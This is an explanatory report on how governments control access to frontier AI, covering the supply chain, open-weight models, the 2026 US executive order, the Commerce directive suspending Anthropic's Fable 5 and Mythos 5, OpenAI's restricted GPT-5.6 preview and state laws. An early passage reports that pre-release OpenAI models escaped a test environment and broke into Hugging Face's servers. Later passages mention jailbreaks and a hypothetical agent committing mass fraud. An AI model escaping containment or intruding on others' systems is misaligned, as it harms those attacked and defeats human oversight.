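# Government controls on access to powerful AI: rules for developers and their reach to individual users

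## What is being controlled, and at which points a government can act

Governments control powerful AI through laws, orders and conditions that determine who may build, release and use the most capable AI models. These models are general-purpose, so one model can write software, answer biology questions and operate a web browser, whereas most earlier AI programs did a single job. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Several other businesses usually stand between the developer and the individual user. A government can impose a rule on any of them, and its choice has a large effect on who bears the burden.

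Most of the demand for control comes from fear of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Five months later, according to press reports collected in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), pre-release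 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press described the system as having acted on its own, though the incident fell well short of permanent loss of control.

### The model as a file of numbers

A modern AI model is a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on a huge number of examples. The finished weights encode what the model has learned, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on a suitable computer. A product such as ChatGPT adds software that is not in that file, including a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

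Making the file is the expensive part. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second without pause would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under twelve days.

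Governments have used training compute to decide which models their rules cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a summary of expert workshops held in 2023, Toner and Fist give three reasons for using training compute: it tracks capability fairly well, officials can measure it, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. A known weakness is that it doesn't count the ability a model can gain after training if its operator lets it work longer on each question. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that might take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries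 many answers.

Two cheaper techniques, fine-tuning and distillation, matter for control because they start from an existing model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a model behaves. A hospital might use it to improve a model's medical notes, but it can also remove the model's refusals. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another and does not require the first model's weights. Some researchers have distilled strong abilities into a model with as few as 1,000 examples, so a developer that guards its weights can still lose some of its advantage if others train on the answers it sells.

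### From the chip maker to the user

The chain starts with the companies that design and manufacture AI chips, such as Nvidia and TSMC. Either the chip maker or a government can block a sale. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, but only if Nvidia was allowed to sell its H200 chip in China. Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and found that computing and hardware was the most concentrated layer they measured. It contained 740 companies, but its ties were as concentrated as if about 18 equal firms held all of them. This is only a rough guide to market power, because the count covers reported relationships instead of sales and the search began from 36 model providers. A chip maker's leverage lies mainly in the sale, because as a seller of hardware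 it doesn't handle model weights or users' requests.

The next point of control is the data centre. Some developers own their data centres and others rent from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that these providers should act as intermediaries for regulators by securing the systems, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and acting against those who break the rules. A cloud company can already refuse a customer or cut off an existing one, and it knows who rents its machines and how many. Looking further into a customer's work raises confidentiality and privacy problems, which the paper treats as a critical challenge.

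A know-your-customer check, in which a provider identifies its customers before serving them, is easier to apply to training than to everyday use. A training run is a long job for a large, identifiable customer, whereas everyday use consists of many small requests, often generated by other software. However, Toner and Fist warn that heavy duties on large clusters could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which regulators would find harder to track.

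The developer has the widest set of controls if its model is closed, meaning the model runs only on servers the developer controls or approves. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes how developers typically set baseline rules that neither business customers nor end users can override. Developers can also identify accounts, meter each request, keep logs and end service. Ansari examined the documentation of four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) as it stood in May 2026 and found such controls in commercial use at all four. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's standard period is 90 days. As enforcement, Anthropic can slow, suspend or terminate a customer's access.

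A developer's control over a closed model has limits. OpenAI lets some customers, with its approval, keep their content out of the logs, and an account is weaker evidence of who sent a request than a full legal identity check. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) adds that a closed model without adequate monitoring or enforcement does not deliver the safety that closed release makes possible. Withdrawing a model also works only if its weights have stayed secret, because thieves who copied them could remove the safeguards and run the model themselves. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025.

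A host may run models for customers or distribute weights for download. Amazon's Bedrock service runs models on Amazon's own machines and sells access to them, so Amazon can identify customers and cut them off much as a developer can. Hugging Face and GitHub let people download weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. A download site can decline to carry a model or delete it later, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but it cannot recall copies that people have already made. Google rents out computing power, trains its own models and hosts Anthropic's, so rules for separate steps may all apply to the same company.

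Business customers build products on models that other companies supply. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) places these firms between AI systems and the public, where they strongly influence how people encounter a model but depend on their suppliers. A bank with a customer-service chatbot can bar a user, read the conversations and drop the model from its own product, but it cannot withdraw the model from anyone else. Sometimes several companies stand between the developer and the user. Cen and colleagues recorded one case in which ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud business. The developer is likely to know less about the user as the number of companies between them grows.

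When the model is closed, the individual user has the least power of anyone in the chain. Each company upstream can refuse service, and instructions from the developer and the business customer override the user's settings.

### What changes when anyone can download the weights

An open-weight model reverses much of this, because its developer publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and alter them. When someone uses a closed model over the internet, their text goes to a data centre, where the provider's servers compute the answer. The provider can log the exchange, filter it, close the account or retire the model for every customer. When someone runs an open-weight model stored on their own laptop, the laptop computes the answer, within the limits of its memory and speed. The request never leaves the machine, so the developer cannot log it and has no account to close.

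Withdrawal fails for the same reason. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button", because people can copy and redistribute the file indefinitely. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licence terms offer weak protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Users can also fine-tune away a model's safeguards at little cost. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened safeguards by accident.

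The developer's best opportunity therefore comes before release. It can test the model, including versions that testers have deliberately fine-tuned for harm, and show it to a small group before publishing it more widely. It can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this filtering can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

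The features of open weights that defeat control are also why many people want them. Users can keep sensitive data on their own devices, researchers can study the model directly, and small groups can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. A person with a local copy also keeps it if the developer goes out of business or a government orders the developer to stop serving customers.

Where a model runs can matter as much as how its developer released it. When a cloud company runs an open-weight model for its customers, it can log requests and close accounts even if the original developer cannot. Developers also offer different degrees of access. Some offer only a chat application, some let other companies' software send requests to the model, and some let customers fine-tune the model without giving them its weights.

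### Four kinds of measure

Governments can intervene along this chain with four kinds of measures. Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a powerful model, until a government body approves it. Registration is less strict, since a company must tell the government about itself or its model but need not wait for permission.

Accountability duties allow a company to carry out the activity but make it answerable for how it does so. The company may have to assess its models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, report serious incidents or allow outside audits. Much of this began as voluntary practice. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions have started to turn such practices into law.

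Access limits restrict who may use a model, or how much of it. A rule might require identity checks, exclude certain countries or reserve the most dangerous functions for approved organisations. Monitoring rules require a company to observe how people use its chips or models, and to keep records or pass them to the authorities. A government could easily combine these categories, for example by granting a licence on condition that the company checks its customers and keeps logs.

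Much of the technology needed to oversee a model in use already exists. Ansari assessed twenty oversight methods and found that fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use commercially. That rating assumes a cooperative company and users of modest skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The evidence came from commercial providers, so it largely doesn't cover people who run open-weight models at home.

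### Whom a rule binds and whom it affects

A rule binds the people or companies that can be penalized for disobeying it. It affects everyone whose choices change as a result, which is often a much larger group. A rule that binds only a developer can still cut off every customer, as when a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. A milder rule that requires a developer to verify its customers' identities also affects those customers, who have to provide a document such as a passport.

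Small differences in wording can determine whether a rule for developers also binds individual users. Toner and Fist discuss a registry in which a large model would have to be registered before anyone could legally use, buy or sell it. Developers would do the paperwork, but read literally, the ban on using unregistered models would also apply to a person who ran one at home. A registry that only required developers to report would not apply to that person.

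This distinction is central to the wider debate over whether to regulate models or their uses. Advocates of regulating models argue that developers bear the cost of compliance, while users remain free to deploy the technology as they see fit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Advocates of regulating uses reply that their approach spares developers from licensing and technical standards. The same paper cautions that rules on use can be just as burdensome, and often more so.

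The promise that users will stay free of legal duties is plausible for closed models, because a few companies control the servers and can carry out a government's rules for all users, even if customers feel the effects. The promise is harder to keep for open-weight models, because once the weights are public, a government that still wants to influence their use must turn to hosts, hardware sellers or the individuals themselves. It is unclear whether effective rules can apply only to a few firms or will eventually have to bind individual users too.

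## How the United States came to control the release of two firms' models in 2026

The first federal duties on frontier developers were reporting requirements. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Neither set of duties gave officials power over when a company released its model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, describes both as small compared with the measures of 2026.

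Four months after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would also rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a measure from late in Biden's term that extended export controls to model weights. The department argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

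The administration's approach changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model named Mythos and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. Conner and the newsletter writer binarybreakaway, in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), both trace the next executive order to that announcement. Trump planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), several technology executives had reportedly objected to the order. One dispute was over how long the government could examine a model before other organisations received it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, the May draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials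 wanted 14, and the signed version settled on 30.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main category is the "covered frontier model", which it leaves officials to define. Several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached that level. Under Biden's order, a company could work out from its planned training compute whether it would have to report. The new tests are secret, so a company has to ask whether its model is covered, though officials may share their assessments with developers.

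The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. A developer that takes part can ask whether an unfinished model is covered and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, and it sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else.

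Section 3 of the order, which contains these provisions, ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only the authority that agencies can claim under that section. The order's general provisions expressly preserve the powers that Congress gave agencies in other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

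### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the second week of June. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. It went to all users, while Mythos 5 went only to a group known as Glasswing partners, as The Tech Outlook reported in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies a company that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's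 report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and left the requirement in force until further notice.

US export law also covers some transfers made entirely inside the country. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Canadian employee, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, called a deemed export. The letter therefore barred foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the models.

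The ban was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too. A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but location doesn't establish nationality. Blocking every foreign connection would still have let foreign nationals in the United States use the models. To identify them, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or residence from its customers, and it had served Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The government gave it ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit group that later sued for records. Anthropic decided that it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide and kept its older models running.

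The government gave little public explanation. In the letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters article published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that the administration maintained Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

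Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal agreement.

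Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the reported jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Outside testers, including US and British government bodies, had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic added that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow one would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government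 should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this account. But the government had given the company only verbal evidence at that point, and it released no technical findings that outsiders could use to check the account.

### Whether using a model online is an export

Commerce relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis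 for that worry, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

A more basic difficulty is that foreign customers of a closed model receive only its answers, not its weights. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote access to software was not an export, and companies have relied on those opinions since. Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it.

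The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might respond. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the department could argue that a model's answers release it gradually through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using on its models. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code, but it still shows that Commerce has not usually treated the mere possibility of extraction as a release.

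Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, which left unsettled whether it had the authority to impose them.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had asked similar questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick of 18 June released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's requirements for interagency review and public notice, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted. If so, the directive would have removed the capability from Anthropic's customers while leaving it available elsewhere.

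### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the department then lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. In his letter, which Axios obtained, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the model the general public had been using, remained restricted.

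On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions he attached, based on a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The formal controls lasted eighteen days, but they left Anthropic with continuing obligations that no published rule imposes on its competitors.

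### OpenAI's limited preview

By then OpenAI had accepted limits on GPT-5.6 before releasing it. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

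The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, a figure from Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Sol, the strongest of three versions, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers during tests but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the most serious cyber category in its safety policy. The company described the preview as a short-term step towards wider availability. It did not want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

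The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this in a statement published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted," and adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but he did not specify them there.

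### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not describe its contents. Officials met companies the next day to discuss it. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would learn the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies had been in the briefing room. Smaller and open-source laboratories worried that rules developed this way would favour large companies with closed models.

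The secrecy goes further than the executive order required, because the order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmarks. It received no documents and sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Stan (2026) reported that month, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition from the left and the right had also called for publication.

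The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but in early November the White House cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That refusal is the latest reported step, so the framework was apparently still unpublished in early December 2026. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists things outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

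### Licensing in practice?

Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the events from June to August amount to a licensing system, even though no single step created one. In his account, the administration now sets the standards a powerful model must meet, chooses who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. The export controls on Anthropic act as a threat to any company that might refuse to cooperate. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) had reached the same conclusion by 29 June, after OpenAI accepted its limited preview.

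Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that officials acted without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. He finds this especially worrying because of the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk". He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

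The administration replies that testing and meetings are voluntary. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI a green light cited the June order as barring mandatory licensing. That overstates the order's disclaimer, which only prevents agencies from using Section 3 as authority for a licensing system. The letter to Anthropic relied on export law and explicitly required the company to apply for a licence.

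Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) described the order as "light-touch". That is a fair reading of the text, which places no binding duty on any developer. But the firm published its assessment on 3 June, nine days before the directive, so it does not cover how the government later used its other powers. Taft, another law firm, warned in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that voluntary participation might become an industry norm.

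Anthropic's case fits Conner's description closely, since the company faced a legal ban that only the government could lift. OpenAI's case fits less clearly, because no binding order against it is publicly known, and a source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost access to its models. Fear of the same treatment may explain only part of its cooperation. But OpenAI did accept a restriction it openly disliked, two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor's models off the market. Kessler made the connection himself in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported.

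The evidence supports Conner's argument for these two companies in June and July, but it is weaker for the claim that a general system exists. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6 without any publicly known restriction, though their models may have fallen below the secret threshold. A licensing system normally also has criteria that applicants can read and a procedure for challenging a refusal, and outsiders cannot tell whether the August framework has either.

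### What the measures required of ordinary users

None of these measures required individuals to register, prove their identity or seek permission. Commerce addressed its directive to Anthropic, and the threatened penalties were for the company's failure to comply. Fable 5 users lost access to it from 12 June until 1 July, and the public waited thirteen days for GPT-5.6 while selected companies used it. Both groups could still use older models.

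If the ban had lasted longer, Anthropic might have found a way to check users' nationality. It could then have reopened the models to Americans, who would have had to prove their status to use them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

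One part of Executive Order 14409, Section 4, concerns individuals directly. It instructs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. It relies on existing laws against hacking and fraud and creates no new crime. It applies equally to a person who uses a company's chatbot and one who runs a model on a home computer, and it does not restrict possession of either kind of model.

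The directive did not affect people running open-weight models at home, because it named two closed models. The August framework may also cover only closed models. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy describes it as a process for certain models whose developers do not release their code to the public. But the executive order has no such limit. It defines a covered model by its cyber capability, so a sufficiently capable open-weight model could qualify.

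## The case for regulating the largest developers as companies

The federal measures of 2026 applied to particular models. Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name, and Executive Order 14409 covers any model that reaches a secret level of hacking ability. California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws whose heaviest duties fall on a few large companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating companies in this way, and its proposal would go further than any of the three states has.

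Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation of frontier developers, which in 2025 meant five to ten American firms, to rely mainly on entity-based triggers. A law's trigger is the test that determines whom it covers. An entity-based trigger depends on a feature of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research each year. A model-based trigger depends on a feature of the model, usually its training compute. Use-based regulation applies to what people do with AI, whoever built the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the resulting rules should be, and say they might disagree with each other about that.

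### Why training compute is a weak proxy

Their main example of a model-based trigger is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of these models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer failed in these duties and such a harm followed, the state attorney general could have sought damages. Critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed compute threshold would gradually cover ordinary developers. Legislators responded by limiting the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

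OpenAI released its o1 model in the month of the veto. Developers had made most earlier progress by training models with more computing power. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o1 to work through a problem before answering. Its ability therefore depended partly on thinking time, which a threshold on training compute does not count. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Its successor, o3-mini, released a few months later, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects and probably fell below the threshold too.

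Training compute is also hard to count. Before reasoning models, about 99% of it went into pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025 industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20% of the total, and they expected that share to grow. Developers now use models to write training material for other models, so lawmakers have to decide whether to count the compute used to produce it. They also have to decide how to count runs that crash and restart from a saved copy, and compute-heavy experiments that achieve nothing. If a future model keeps learning while customers use it, its training compute could keep rising until it passes any threshold.

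AI that does AI research would also make a threshold harder to apply. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses the design to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model is covered because of where its design came from. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all of these questions can be answered, but they worry that two states might answer them differently, so that a model is covered in one state and not in the other. Companies could also plan their training to stay just under the threshold, and regulators might then audit their records at great expense without making anyone safer.

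The prediction that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon cover ordinary developers had not come true by August 2026. Only the largest training runs reached it, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The evidence from o1-mini and o3-mini is harder to dismiss, and ARI itself calls compute an imperfect proxy that regulators should review on a fixed schedule.

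A law could avoid proxies by applying to any model with a specified dangerous ability, as Executive Order 14409 does for hacking. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise caution, because researchers still disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to test their own models for these abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. The federal process reduces this problem to the extent that officials do the testing, but developers decide whether to take part.

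A rule that examines models one at a time would miss risks that come from a company's operations or from several models used together. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model. A company might also own a very capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the danger would arise only when someone combined them.

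### Why rules on use burden so many users

Rules on use avoid the problem of measuring models, but they apply to many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. There were closely similar bills in at least a dozen states. HB 1709 covered AI systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for each such use.

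The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could have included minor steps toward the final one. An employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a chatbot. A court could have rejected such a reading, but employers could not have relied on that. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such burdens to deter some companies from using AI at all.

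HB 1709 is an extreme example, and a narrower law, such as one against AI-assisted fraud, would burden few honest users. But even well-drafted rules on use are poorly suited to a model that learns during training to deceive people, because its users can do little to detect the problem and may be its victims. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) describes an AI agent that commits 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would have to respond to each fraud, while the developer might have had no duty to prevent them.

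### A trigger based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan base their alternative on financial regulation. Drug regulators in the United States approve individual products, which makes sense because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier when the manufacturer changes its procedures. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's controls fail, so many of the bank's legal duties depend on its size and other features. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's products, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards after release and its safety depends on how well the company monitors and repairs it.

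The sample statute covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. That term covers only work on models that learn from extensive, diverse data and are meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. Money spent on software that only processes insurance claims would not count. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with one based on training compute.

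The reasoning is that companies change their training methods much faster than their budgets. A spending trigger would almost certainly have covered OpenAI both before and after it developed o1, and the resulting rules could have applied to o1-mini as well. Legislators without technical training can also follow a company's spending more easily than its methods. But research spending is also hard to count. A large technology company would have to decide how much of the cost of a shared data centre or a researcher's salary belongs to general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss creative accounting as a form of evasion, but they do not work through honest disagreements about how to divide these costs.

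An entity-based law can also change what companies report. A law that requires a report for every new model has to define "new", which is hard when, as Ball notes, developers update their models almost weekly. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies instead report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in any system they are training, storing or using. Companies would also report major decisions between these regular reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe stricter options, including a chief risk officer who answers to the board, outside auditors, and inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

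### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. No state has adopted a threshold based on research spending. None of the laws names a company, but so few companies qualify that the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* could identify Anthropic and OpenAI as covered by the Illinois act.

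California's SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, which settles one of the disputes about measurement. A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

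Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for and respond to catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or evading control. Large developers also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These rules do not require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

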